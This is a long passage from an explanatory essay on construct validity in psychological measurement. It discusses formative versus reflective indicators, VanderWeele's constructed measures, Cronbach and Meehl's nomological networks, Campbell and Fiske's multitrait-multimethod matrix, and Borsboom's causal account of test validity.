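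The simulation supports Bollen's claim about correct models but doesn't show how often researchers' models are correct. In his 2007 article, Bollen also accepts that misspecification goes undetected when a model has too few outcomes. The practical disagreement is about how common that is, and the usual example, a regression-like model with one or two convenient outcomes, favours Howell and colleagues.

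### Can a cause of something be a measure of it?

Edwards objects to the ambiguity of formative constructs as well as their shifting weights. He compares a formative construct to a badly written survey question that requires a single rating for an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness. Survey designers would split it into three questions, but combining the answers into one variable brings the ambiguity back.

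His main objection is that a cause and its effect must be distinct. If income is part of socioeconomic status, it is a mistake to draw a causal arrow between them, because a part does not cause the whole it belongs to. Edwards also points out that the x in the equation is a score, such as the number someone writes on a form. Writing a higher number doesn't raise anyone's status, but having more money does. The number is an effect of the money, with errors because people misremember their income or want to keep it private.

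He proposes two replacements. If the construct is only a combination of its parts, researchers can delete it and study the parts together. If it is something more, each part should become a construct with its own reflective indicators and an arrow to η. The construct η should also have direct reflective indicators. For socioeconomic status, one such indicator could be a question asking people how high they are on the social ladder.

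Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, examined seven common criticisms, including the ones about parts, error and several dimensions. They found that critics often fault causal indicators for problems that belong to composites, or treat problems shared by all indicators as if only causal ones had them. The part–whole objection seems to apply mainly to composites. Bollen and Bauldry define socioeconomic status as a person's overall standing in a society's system of stratification, and a salary is not part of that standing in the way that a javelin throw is part of a decathlon. The objection about errors is even easier to answer, because Edwards's own replacement avoids it and keeps the arrows that run into η.

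The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Both accept that income can affect status, but they differ over whether a cause of status can count as a measure of it. The number of cigarettes a person smokes affects their lungs and helps predict the damage, but a doctor measures the damage with a scan. Rhemtulla and colleagues would treat causal indicators the same way, and would not call them measurements.

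Bollen and Bauldry can answer that causal indicators have to fit the definition of the concept, which cigarettes don't. But the closer an indicator comes to the definition, the more it looks like a part of the concept instead of a cause. Time spent with friends is some of a person's total social interaction, so it is hardly a cause of it. A causal indicator has to belong to the concept without being a component of it. Perceived health is one of the few examples where this seems natural, because a stay in hospital is clearly different from a person's opinion of their health.

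### Telling the models apart

The oldest test is a thought experiment about whether a change in the construct would change all its indicators, and whether a change in one indicator would change the construct. If people came to feel healthier, they would presumably rate their health higher and be more satisfied with it, but their hospital stay last year would still have happened. A new hospital stay would probably change how healthy they feel. Bollen and Bauldry therefore treat the three medical events as causal indicators and the two ratings as reflective ones. Statisticians call this combination a MIMIC model, for "multiple indicators, multiple causes".

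The thought experiment is only as reliable as the theory behind it. Edwards would reject its first step in many examples because, for instance, a change in someone's *reported* income changes nothing else.

The tetrad test uses data. It can separate the models because four causal indicators, unlike four reflective ones, imply nothing about the tetrads. The health survey has correlations between seeing a doctor (1), being in hospital last year (2), self-rated health (3) and satisfaction with health (4). The products are

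- 1 with 2, 3 with 4: 0.34 × 0.56 = 0.19
- 1 with 3, 2 with 4: 0.23 × 0.26 = 0.06
- 1 with 4, 2 with 3: 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.07

A single common cause requires all three to be equal. The MIMIC model requires only the last two to be equal, because it does not constrain how the medical events correlate with each other. Bollen and Bauldry ran the test on all five questions. They could reject the model with five reflective indicators (p < 0.001) but not the MIMIC model (p = 0.44).

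This is evidence against one common cause, but weaker evidence for the MIMIC arrows, because two correlated constructs would give the same pattern in these four variables. Being ill during the year could cause both the doctor's visit and the hospital stay, and perceived health could cause both ratings. Bollen and Bauldry say that such checks are not conclusive and that the choice also depends on theory.

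Researchers can also check whether the weights stay the same when the outcomes change. Franke and colleagues did this with data on 331 films. Their formative construct was the attractiveness of a film's personnel, with the power of its star, its director and its producer as indicators. When the outcomes were the numbers of cinema screens in the first and second weeks, the star had the largest weight (0.20, against 0.12 for the director). When the outcomes were professional reviews and viewers' ratings, only the director had a significant weight. When the outcomes were short-term and long-term box office takings, all three indicators had significant weights, and the director's was the largest, at 0.20.

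Each of these three models fitted the data well, so a researcher who ran only one would have seen no problem. The outcomes within each pair correlated at least 0.83, which makes it easy for any set of predictors to affect both in the same proportion. VHS and DVD rentals correlated only 0.56, and the model for that pair failed because star power affected DVD rentals more than VHS rentals. When all eight outcomes were modeled together, a fit index that is 1 for a perfect model fell to 0.51.

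This last result gives Bollen some support, since the misspecification did show up once there were enough different outcomes. It also supports the practical worry of Howell and colleagues, because three separate studies could each have reported a well-fitting model of "personnel attractiveness" with quite different weights for stars and directors. Stable weights are strong evidence only if the outcomes have little in common apart from the construct.

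### VanderWeele's constructed measures

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele thinks both models are usually wrong. His *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) separates the basic version of each model from a structural version. The basic formative model only describes how η depends on the indicators. The structural one adds that the indicators affect other things, such as people's health, only through η. Researchers tend to test the basic version, if they test either, and then talk as though the structural version were true.

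His example is social integration. Researchers scored 76,362 American nurses from 0 to 3 on each of four indicators: attending religious services, taking part in community groups, having close friends and being married. They added up the scores and recorded who developed heart disease between 1992 and 2014. The quarter of the nurses with the highest totals had a 21% lower rate than the quarter with the lowest, after adjustment for age, income, blood pressure and other factors. When the researchers looked at the indicators one by one, attending religious services more than once a week was associated with an 18% lower rate, and the other three made practically no difference, so the result for the total doesn't show that social integration as a whole protects the heart.

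If social integration were a single thing that affected the heart, every indicator contributing to it should show some effect. VanderWeele admits that the association with religious services may be due to confounding, and that the other indicators might matter more for happiness or income. He argues that "social integration" probably has no single effect on anything. *Social connection and cognitive health* (2026) classifies a popular index of this kind as a composite that assumes equal weights and no measurement error, and warns that these assumptions often fail.

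VanderWeele accepts the formative view that researchers make their measures out of indicators, but he objects to treating the result as the reality under study, since adding up four answers doesn't create anything that could protect a heart. He also accepts the reflective view that some reality gives rise to the indicators, but not the assumption that this reality varies along one dimension. Even religious attendance varies in several ways, because services differ in length, content and what they demand of people. He would draw arrows from a complicated reality to the indicators, and from the indicators to the measure. The construct is separate from these, an idea that people form from ordinary language and then make precise. He applies the same account to intelligence, the textbook case of a reflective construct.

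This means that nearly every measure is a constructed one, so we need another way to interpret its associations. VanderWeele adapts one from work on treatments that come in several versions. Suppose that, among otherwise similar people, those who score 7 on the index have less heart disease than those who score 6. Imagine a trial that gives each person in one group a social life drawn at random from those of people who score 7, and each person in the other group one drawn from those of people who score 6. The association estimates the difference in heart disease between the two groups. This interpretation holds, whether or not η exists, if the researchers have controlled for confounding and the score gives no further information about heart disease once the details of a person's social life are known.

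Running this trial would require knowing which details matter, and a doctor could not tell from the result whether to recommend friends or church. VanderWeele therefore wants researchers to report results for each item where possible. A measure used as an outcome is less of a problem, because people who value all the items equally can reasonably average them, whether or not a single variable underlies them.

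VanderWeele also blames the reflective model for researchers' habit of leaving constructs undefined. They propose some items, run a factor analysis and expect the results to show what the construct is. This is how a scale for hope came to include the statement "I've been pretty successful in life", even though a person can hope without having succeeded. Similarly, a scale for resilience came to include pride in one's achievements. VanderWeele wants researchers to define the construct first and then explain whether each item is necessary for it, sufficient for it or only an illustration.

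## Cronbach and Meehl: a construct is known by its place in a network of laws

VanderWeele's advice assumes that somebody can define the construct. Cronbach and Meehl thought nobody could yet do so for constructs like anxiety. Finding out what anxiety is would take a good deal of research into how it behaves, and their article explains how to judge a test while that research continues.

### When no criterion is good enough

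Psychologists in the 1950s usually validated a test by correlating it with a criterion, which is something the tester already trusts or cares about. An employer might ask applicants to move blocks around because the scores may predict how well they will do the job. A school can replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test if the same pupils do well on both. A tester doesn't need a criterion if the questions are a fair sample of the subject, such as words from the list that the class had to learn.

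None of these methods works for "compulsive rigidity". In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a psychologist suspects that patients who count the dots in a figure are compulsively rigid, and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid anyway. The patient was easy-going but had leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots seems no worse a sign of rigidity than straightening blotters. If four such tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all correlate, the sensible conclusion is that all five measure something in common, and there is no reason to treat the psychiatrist's ratings as the standard for the other four.

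Operationalists would avoid the problem by letting a procedure define the quality. But theorists who study hunger rarely mean by it the number of hours since an animal last ate, if only because that ignores how much energy the animal has used. Cronbach and Meehl recommended construct validation for such cases, where no criterion or set of questions fully defines the quality the tester wants to measure.

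### How the thermometer overtook the hand

A criterion can also be useful at first and lose its authority later. People had a notion of temperature because some things feel hotter than others. The height of a column of mercury turned out to rise with how hot things felt, though the two had no obvious connection. Observers also agreed better about the mercury than about their sensations. Samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost in a straight line with it. Physicists then worked out the kinetic theory, which explains the expansion of mercury by the motion of unobservable particles. By then, when a thermometer reading conflicted with how hot something felt, people trusted the thermometer.

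Cronbach and Meehl saw the same thing in intelligence testing. Alfred Binet's test was first accepted because its scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions, and psychologists would have discarded it if they hadn't. Fifty years later, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, a psychologist would trust the score and look for whatever was hurting his schoolwork or distorting the teachers' judgment.

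The case for the thermometer is stronger, because its readings fit precise regularities that a theory explained. The IQ test had much less evidence and theory to support it, and a psychologist who always sides with the score could never discover that the teachers were right.

### The six principles

Cronbach and Meehl set out their philosophy of science in six principles, which in plainer words are:

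1. To make clear what something is, state the laws in which it occurs. The connected laws of a theory form a *nomological network*, from the Greek word for law.
2. A law may relate observable quantities to each other, constructs to observables, or constructs to each other. It may hold without exception or only statistically.
3. Science can admit a construct only if it occurs in such a network and at least some of the laws involve observables.
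4. Learning more about a construct means adding laws to the network or making the existing ones more definite.
5. A new construct or law earns its place if it leads to predictions that observations confirm, or if it reduces the number of laws needed to predict the same observations. When observations do not fit, scientists have some freedom in deciding what to change.
6. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if their positions in the network tie them to the same construct.

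Under the first principle, the laws implicitly define the construct, somewhat as the rules of chess define a bishop. Anyone who knows how the piece moves and captures knows what it is, without a separate definition. The sixth principle allows physicists to use one concept of temperature for both the sun and a room, although nobody could put the same thermometer in both. Strict operationalists would have to use two concepts.

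The third principle requires a construct to be connected to something observable. The chain of reasoning between them may be long, but other people must be able to inspect it, and they must accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't.

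### Test X and anxiety

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the method with an imaginary test, X. It correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them that they have failed a psychology exam. As a prediction of sweating, this needs no interpretation. But if the test's author says that X measures proneness to anxiety, somebody can object that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. Further studies then give these results:

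| Other variable | Correlation with X |
|---|---|
| Fraternity brothers' ratings of the student's tenseness | 0.45 |
| Loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shocks | 0.55 |
| Taylor Anxiety Scale | 0.68 |
| Social class, vocational aim, value-orientation | negligible |

Average scores on X are highest among patients with an anxiety diagnosis, followed by people with reactive depression, people without a diagnosis, and people with a psychopathic personality. Sweating at the threat of failing psychology correlates 0.60 with sweating at the threat of failing mathematics.

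This last figure does little to separate the two interpretations, because an ambitious student would worry about both exams. A threat of losing money would have been a better test. The negligible correlations are more informative, because we would expect academic ambition to correlate with social class or career plans, and a theory of anxiety requires neither correlation. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that it is "fairly safe" to reject the ambition hypothesis. They would have substantial confidence that X measures anxiety proneness if the current theory of anxiety can accommodate all the positive correlations and does not predict any that the studies failed to find.

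So whether a correlation supports a test depends on a theory. Items about dominance should correlate with each other if there is a general tendency to dominate, but for other constructs high internal consistency may lower a test's validity. A correlation can also be too high. L. L. Thurstone and E. J. Chave supported their scale of attitudes to the church by showing that church members and people who didn't go to church scored differently. If the scores had separated the two groups perfectly, the scale would have been measuring attendance. Similarly, an intelligence item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect.

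### How much of a test is creativity?

Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how much of the variance in a test's scores comes from the construct, rather than just conclude that the test "is valid". Usually there is no perfect measure of the construct to compare the test with, so researchers can only set bounds on that share.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test, in a theory that defines creativity as independent of knowledge. The test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of 0.40 is 0.16, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance (the part that isn't random error) is irrelevant to creativity, and at most 84% can come from creativity.

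For the lower bound they use a laboratory task, Maier's hat-rack problem, in which people have to improvise a hat rack from two poles and a clamp. This is far from an ideal measure of creativity, but creativity should help. Suppose the test correlates 0.60 with performance on it. If creativity is all that the two have in common, then in the notation of the reflective model

0.60 = λ_test × λ_task

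Neither loading can exceed 1, so λ_test is at least 0.60, and creativity accounts for at least 36% (0.60²) of the variance. The share seems to lie between 36% and 84%, and more studies would narrow the range.

Cronbach and Meehl call the lower bound tentative because the test might share something besides creativity with the laboratory task. If both load 0.40 on arithmetic knowledge, for example, it contributes 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 to their correlation. That leaves 0.44 for creativity, and the lower bound falls from 36% to 0.44², or about 19%.

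### When a prediction fails

Suppose a theory of paranoia predicts certain signs in patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and researchers don't find them. The signs may not measure what the testers thought, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been poor. If the study was sound, the investigator has to decide whether to revise the interpretation of the signs or the theory. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to deciding which end of an undependable bridge to move.

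This gives test developers a lot of freedom. A developer who trusts the test may say "so much the worse for the theory" and change the network, perhaps by dividing anxiety into two types. Cronbach and Meehl warn that "this way lies delusion" unless the developer goes on to test a better theory. Any change to the network or the scoring has to be checked against fresh data, because it may only fit the peculiarities of one sample. People who use tests in practice have less freedom. If sound evidence goes against a test, they should not use it until somebody has reconciled it with the construct.

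### Campbell and Fiske's table

The six principles give no guidance on which studies to run first. Campbell and Fiske (1959) supplied a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Trochim's methods textbook chapter, *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describes this procedure as partly an attempt to give researchers the usable method that the network idea lacked.

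Every score depends on the trait and on the method of measuring it. Two questionnaires may correlate because some people tend to agree with any statement, for example. A researcher should therefore measure at least two traits by at least two methods, as different as possible, and correlate everything with everything. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same trait. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not track a different trait. Campbell and Fiske took one of their examples from a study of 166 people, which measured intelligence and effort both by ratings from peers and by objective measures:

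| | Intelligence, peers | Effort, peers | Intelligence, objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, peers | 0.66 | | |
| Intelligence, objective | 0.46 | 0.29 | |
| Effort, objective | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The two measures of intelligence correlate 0.46 and the two measures of effort 0.40, which looks like decent convergent evidence. These values should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, but peers' ratings of intelligence correlate as highly with objective effort (0.46) as with objective intelligence. They should ideally also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but the two peer ratings correlate 0.66. The objective measures of intelligence and effort are almost uncorrelated, so most of that 0.66 is probably a halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect raises their ratings in others.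 With three or more traits, one would also check that the pattern of correlations between traits is the same for every method.

High correlations can invalidate a test, too. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence. Three of its parts, which measured memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognizing other people's mental states, had an average correlation of 0.28 with each other and 0.33 with parts of an ordinary mental test that used different kinds of task. The results gave no reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

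Campbell and Fiske found few complete tables in the literature, and most of those were discouraging. They considered one study typical of psychology's best work on personality ratings. In that study, 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and their teammates on 22 traits, and staff also rated the trainees. Teammates' ratings of assertiveness correlated 0.71 with the staff's and 0.46 with the trainees' own. The figures for "unshakable poise" were 0.20 and 0.14.

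Even a good table leaves some questions open. Scores on mechanical and electrical facts correlate 0.49 or 0.45 when one subject is tested with words and the other with pictures. This could reflect general workshop experience or a talent for multiple-choice tests, since both sets of questions had that format. Campbell and Fiske thought that telling which would require methods and traits that differed more. They also pointed out that agreement between two clearly different methods can be enough to show convergence, but no study can show that a trait differs from every other trait. For example, a test of social poise may be distinct from a test of taste in art and still measure leadership.

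They thought this work should come before any test of the wider theory. Suppose a theory predicts that A correlates with B but not with C, and the researcher measures A and B by questionnaire and C by observing behaviour. The data may confirm the prediction only because A and B share a method. The nomological network would then seem to fit even though the measures were bad. Researchers later built statistical models that estimate the effects of traits and methods separately. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (2026) reports that these models often fail to reach a solution and do not always distinguish traits from methods clearly, and it proposes a version of the original table that uses correlations between latent variables.

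### Too many attributes fit

The best-known critics of the network idea are Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden. Their own definition of validity, in *The concept of validity* (2004), requires that the attribute exist and cause the scores. They object that psychology has few networks detailed enough to single out one attribute. Suppose a network relates intelligence positively to general knowledge and negatively to criminal behaviour, and an IQ test correlates 0.5 with a knowledge test and −0.4 with months spent in prison. The data match the theory, but years of schooling would probably fit the same network, and schooling isn't intelligence. A theory in physics might be restrictive enough that only one quantity has all the right relations.

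Cronbach and Meehl had conceded much of this. They wrote that psychology works with "crude, half-explicit formulations" and that when many strands of the network are missing, the implicit definition of a construct is "disturbingly loose". On their account, we will know precisely what anxiety is only when we know all the laws involving it.

Cronbach and Meehl nevertheless thought that a sketchy network could be useful. Their evidence was the "psychopathic deviate" scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire for psychiatric diagnosis. The scale was developed on hospital patients, but later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, high-school dropouts, students whose classmates thought them irresponsible, and nurses whose supervisors described them as not shy. No simple description of behaviour covers both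 "trigger-happy hunters and Broadway actors". Yet any clinician who knew the questionnaire would have guessed these results, so clinicians must have had some theory of what the scale measures.

The example is good evidence that the scale measures something fairly general. It is weaker evidence that the network defines the construct, because the clinicians' theory was mostly unstated and Cronbach and Meehl require a reasonably explicit network. Boldness or impulsiveness might fit all of these groups about as well as psychopathic deviance does. This is a more serious problem than vagueness, because several quite different attributes might satisfy the whole description, whereas a vague concept only has unclear boundaries.

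### One network with two jobs

Another objection is that the network has to both define the construct and test the measure. Suppose people with high scores on X do not sweat more when someone threatens them. If the laws define anxiety, a researcher who deletes the law about sweating has changed the meaning of "anxiety", and so has changed the question of whether X measures it. Cronbach and Meehl accept this, writing that to alter the network in this way is "in effect, redefining the construct". Their demand for fresh data prevents a researcher from fitting the theory to a single sample, but X could still pass every new test while the construct's definition changed slightly each time.

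Stone (2022), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, distinguishes construct validity, which a measure has in relation to a construct, from construct legitimacy, which belongs to the construct itself. Psychologists tend to confuse the two. On this view, a researcher can ask whether a test measures anxiety as psychologists now conceive it, and separately ask whether that conception is any good.

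In practice this requires part of the network to stay fixed while the researcher tests the rest. Cronbach and Meehl note that a subtheory may have so much varied evidence behind it that a failed prediction counts only against the test, or a test may be so well supported that the failure counts against the theory. They thought most cases in psychology fell between these extremes, and the objection still applies to those.

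### Does research start from a blank spot?

The network idea also suggests that researchers start with a theory that has a gap surrounded by laws, then look for a test to fill it. Borsboom and colleagues object that science does not start this way. People suspected that children differ in intelligence long before they had any laws about it, and tight laws are more likely to come at the end of research than at the beginning. If the network had to come first, nobody could even suspect that IQ tests measure intelligence.

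The thermometer story supports the objection, since people talked about heat without any theory of it. But Cronbach and Meehl told that story themselves, and they expected a new construct to have few connections and to "send out roots" as research proceeds. At first it might only summarize a cluster of observations, with a guess that similar observations will belong to it too. They do write that a network "must exist" before anyone can validate a claim about a test, but this is a requirement for evidence. A psychologist with no network could still correctly suspect that a test measures intelligence. The objection succeeds only if the network also determines whether the claim is true.

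### Was it a realist theory all along?

Whether it does depends on how one reads the 1955 article, which early readers interpreted in opposite ways. Some were positivists, who wanted to use words like "anxiety" without claiming they referred to anything unobservable. For them, validity is just a match between the network and the data, and the three objections are serious. Borsboom and colleagues say this confuses meaning with reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different meanings but refer to the same planet, and what matters for a test is whether "intelligence" refers to anything.

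Much of the article also fits a realist view. Cronbach and Meehl ask which constructs "account for variance in test performance", and they sympathize with attempts to describe psychological processes that performance reveals but that are distinct from it. Their account of temperature ends with unobservable particles. A realist can also accept their claim that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'", because a theory can be true even if no one can prove it.

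On the realist reading, the network helps researchers find the attribute, and a match is evidence that they have found it. Loose networks are then less damaging, because they leave researchers unsure which attribute a test measures, which is common in science. But accepting this reading means accepting much of the critics' argument, because the match no longer makes a test valid.

### A programme that few people tried

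Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, is an unreserved realist reader. He points to the definition of a construct as an attribute "reflected in test performance" and concludes that Cronbach and Meehl had a reflective model in mind. He thinks they would have called their networks structural equation models if those had existed in 1955. Such a model combines factor analysis with equations relating the latent variables to each other, so it can include all three kinds of law from the second principle. (The network models in which symptoms affect each other directly are something else, since they contain no latent variables that could be constructs.)

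Schimmack argues that psychologists adopted the term "construct validity" but ignored Cronbach and Meehl's programme. Many articles report only that a test is reliable, meaning that its scores are consistent. But a reliable measure can still be invalid, as hair length would be if it were used to measure intelligence. The most widely used measure of self-esteem dates from 1965, and Schimmack says that nobody has quantified its construct validity.

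He recommends at least three independent methods for each construct, because the correlation between two methods doesn't determine their loadings. A correlation of 0.40 between people's self-ratings and their friends' ratings of them could mean loadings of 0.63 and 0.63, or 0.80 and 0.50. Suppose a third measure, of behaviour, correlates 0.32 with the self-ratings and 0.20 with the friends' ratings. If the three measures share only the construct, the squared loading of the self-ratings is 0.40 × 0.32 / 0.20 = 0.64, so 64% of their variance is valid. The few real studies suggest that about 30% to 50% of the variance in rating scales is valid.

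One of his examples concerns attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Mothers, fathers and teachers rated whether children listen and whether they are organized. The six correlations between different people's ratings of the same item averaged 0.42, compared with 0.40 when different people rated different items, so the ratings hardly distinguish between the two symptoms. In a structural equation model, the latent variables correlated at 0.99. Ratings of both items by the same person correlated between 0.56 and 0.70, so a researcher who had asked only the mothers might have taken "listens" and "organized" for two related but separate symptoms.

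This example shows that the method can correct psychologists' ideas about their constructs, and it needed very little theory. It is less clear whether the larger programme was ever workable. Schimmack quotes the validity theorist Michael Kane's reply that most areas of research lack the theory the programme requires. Even Meehl wrote in 1978 that most theories in fields such as clinical and personality psychology were "technologically worthless". *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes replacing nomological networks with theories that researchers judge by how well they explain things. Nomological networks still have defenders, including Freiesleben, who argued for them in 2026 in connection with language models.

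Larsen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGNS*, say that the laws of anxiety remain undiscovered 70 years after Cronbach and Meehl. They attribute this to the length of questionnaires, since people will answer only so many questions and a typical study therefore validates between 7 and 30 indicators at a time. They trained a language model to turn each survey question into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that questions about the same construct get similar lists. They then used the model to build three networks containing more than 550,000 indicators.

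They then looked at 31 questions about anxiety and 35 about depression from a widely used set of medical questionnaires. The average correlation between the number lists was 0.75 for pairs of anxiety questions, 0.78 for pairs of depression questions and 0.68 for mixed pairs. One mixed pair is "I felt indecisive", from the anxiety scale, and "I had trouble making decisions", from the depression scale. In the larger network, most of the 66 questions fell on a single dimension of emotional distress.

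These correlations are between the questions, not between people's answers to them. The model learned from existing questionnaires which questions researchers group together, so its network partly reproduces those researchers' ideas about constructs. The network is useful for finding scales that have nearly the same questions under different names. But Cronbach and Meehl also wanted laws that connect anxiety with sweating, exams and electric shocks, and comparing the wording of questions cannot establish those laws.

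## Borsboom: the attribute must exist and must cause the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden thought that a network of laws, however complete, does not make a test valid. The definition that Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004 mentions no laws, theories or other tests. On this definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if:

- the attribute exists;
- "variations in the attribute causally produce variation in the measurement outcomes".

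An IQ test is therefore valid for intelligence if people really differ in intelligence and these differences cause differences in their scores. The test's validity doesn't depend on whether anybody has evidence for this, or on whether the test is useful or fair.

Borsboom defended the definition at length in his dissertation, where he expected many readers to say they already teach it to their students. The psychologist Truman Kelley had written in 1927 that a test is valid if it measures what it purports to measure. But by 2004 most validity theorists had moved to more complicated accounts, nearly all of which contradicted the simple one.

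### The argument

Borsboom cannot see how "Test X measures the attitude towards nuclear energy" and "Attitudes do not exist" could both be true, since a test cannot measure something that doesn't exist. On a positivist reading of Cronbach and Meehl, both could be true as long as the test's correlations match the laws about attitudes. Samuel Messick, whose 1989 chapter became the leading account of validity, also applied the concept of validity to attributes that are not real, which Borsboom finds puzzling.

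The attribute must also cause the scores, because an attribute can exist without affecting the test. A warm room makes the mercury in a thermometer rise, but warming the bulb with a finger does not heat the room. A correlation is the same in both directions, so it cannot show the direction of causation. Psychologists who are wary of the word "cause" often write that traits "manifest" or "express" themselves in scores, and Borsboom thinks they mean that traits cause scores.

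Borsboom also argues from research practice. Cronbach and Meehl told researchers to rule out rival hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that a test of anxiety really measures ambition. Borsboom argues that these hypotheses compete with the claim that a real attribute produces the differences in scores, so that claim is what researchers mean by validity. If validity meant only that a test is useful, researchers would have to rule out rivals to any claim of usefulness. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test, comes in a box heavy enough to be useful as a weapon, but no psychologist tries to rule out rivals to that claim.

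A defender of networks could answer that the rivals are only competing descriptions, and that the network for anxiety fits the data better than the network for ambition. This answer works only if the networks are detailed enough to single out one attribute, and Borsboom thinks psychology mostly lacks such networks.

His last reason is that measurement procedures share only the assumption that the measured attribute plays a causal role somewhere in the chain of events that ends in a score. Scientists measure length, blood pressure, brain size and intelligence by very different methods, but they make this assumption in every case.

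### What does "measures" mean?

Borsboom had earlier held a different view. In *Validity and Truth* (2003), Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh proposed that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if the sentence "Scores on this test measure this attribute" is true. They then asked what would make "IQ scores measure intelligence" true, and found that the answer varies with the theory of measurement:

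| Theory | A score measures an attribute if ... | IQ tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental measurement theory | the numbers preserve relations that people can observe, such as which rod is longer | measure nothing, since people with different patterns of answers can get the same IQ |
| Classical test theory, where the attribute is a person's average score over imaginary repetitions of the test | the average score rises with the attribute | measure their own average, as every test does |
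| Classical test theory, where the attribute lies outside the test | the average score rises with the attribute | measure intelligence, if it exists, and an indefinite number of other things |
| Latent variable theory, with one latent variable | the expected score rises with that variable and depends systematically on nothing else | measure intelligence only if nothing else affects the scores systematically |

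They concluded that neither logic nor data forces anyone to choose one of these theories. So whether IQ tests really measure intelligence is partly a matter of convention.

In his dissertation Borsboom withdrew this conclusion. He now thought that classical test theory has no serious account of measurement, and that fundamental measurement theory and latent variable theory converge once they are repaired. Fundamental measurement theory has to allow for error and stop requiring that researchers be able to manipulate the attribute, which is unreasonable for something like intelligence. Both theories then require an attribute that exists and causes the results. He also dropped the requirement that a test depend on only one attribute, because he considered it unrealistic for psychology.

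Supporters of fundamental measurement theory care most about observable relations and experimental control, so they can reject the repairs and continue to say that IQ tests measure nothing.

### Validity and validation

In this account, validity is a property that a test has or lacks, and validation is research to find out whether the test has it. A test could therefore be valid even if nobody has studied it, or invalid despite a lot of supporting evidence. Several familiar "kinds of validity" are kinds of research. "Face validity" means that somebody asked people what they thought of the test, and "predictive validity" means that somebody checked whether the scores predict anything interesting.

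Validity is also all-or-nothing, because differences in the attribute either cause differences in the scores or they don't. Cronbach and Meehl wanted to state the degree of validity, as in their bounds for the creativity test. Borsboom thinks such figures concern how well a test measures creativity, a question that makes sense only if the test measures creativity at all. The figures also depend on who takes the test. In a group of equally creative people, creativity would account for none of the variance in scores.

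He doubts that anyone could rank tests by overall quality. Suppose intelligence accounts for more of the variance in the WAIS than in the Stanford-Binet, but the WAIS is biased against women and the Stanford-Binet is not. Psychometricians have good methods for estimating reliability and bias separately, but no rule for weighing one against the other.

Under this definition, even a test that is unreliable or biased against an ethnic group can be valid, as long as differences in the intended attribute have some effect on its scores. Borsboom accepts both consequences.

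### Thunder, metre sticks and weighing scales

Borsboom uses several cases to argue against the idea that validity is a correlation between the test and the attribute. J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. Almost no two variables in social science have a correlation of exactly zero, so on Guilford's view nearly everything would be a slightly valid measure of everything else.

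Suppose someone records the loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning from the same place, and the readings correlate perfectly. Both depend on the distance and strength of the discharge. On the causal definition, the sound meter doesn't measure the light, because the light that reaches the observer does not make the thunder loud. The meter is valid for the distance and strength of the discharge, since both affect the loudness. If validity were correlation, the meter would also be a perfect measure of the light. The psychologists Schmidt and Hunter wrote in 1999 that perfectly correlated constructs are the same construct under two labels, but the loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning are different attributes.

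The metre stick shows a different problem with correlations. If someone measures rods of many lengths without error, the readings correlate perfectly with the true lengths, but if the rods all have the same length, there is no correlation. A correlational theorist would then have to say that the stick has stopped being a valid measure of length. The causal definition avoids this because it requires that the readings would differ if the rods differed in length.

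Borsboom's third case is height and weight, which correlate about 0.80 in the general population. He says it would be an abuse of language to claim that a weighing scale measures people's height. Most people would agree, but his definition doesn't clearly rule that claim out. Height exists, and differences in height cause differences in the scale's readings, since tall people weigh more partly because they are tall. Both of his conditions therefore seem to hold.

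Larroulet Philippi (2021) generalizes this point in *Valid for What?*. If an attribute X causes R, R causes P, and a test responds to P, then differences in X cause differences in the test scores. A valid measure of any effect of X would therefore be a valid measure of X, however long the causal chain.

Borsboom's other examples make it hard to deny that a weighing scale could measure height among people of identical build. He says that the height of grass can be a valid measure of the genetic quality of the seed, and also of whether somebody has mown part of the lawn. A verbal IQ test could, in principle, measure dyslexia among people who are alike in everything else that affects their scores. If he accepts that the scale can measure height, he can't use it as an example against correlational views. Otherwise he needs a further condition about how directly the attribute must affect the score.

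### Evidence from how people answer

If validity consists in a causal link, the best evidence for it should concern that link. Borsboom and colleagues therefore argue that validation research should study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores, rather than the attribute's relations with other attributes. A table like Campbell and Fiske's can help, but it cannot replace an account of how differences in the attribute lead people to answer differently.

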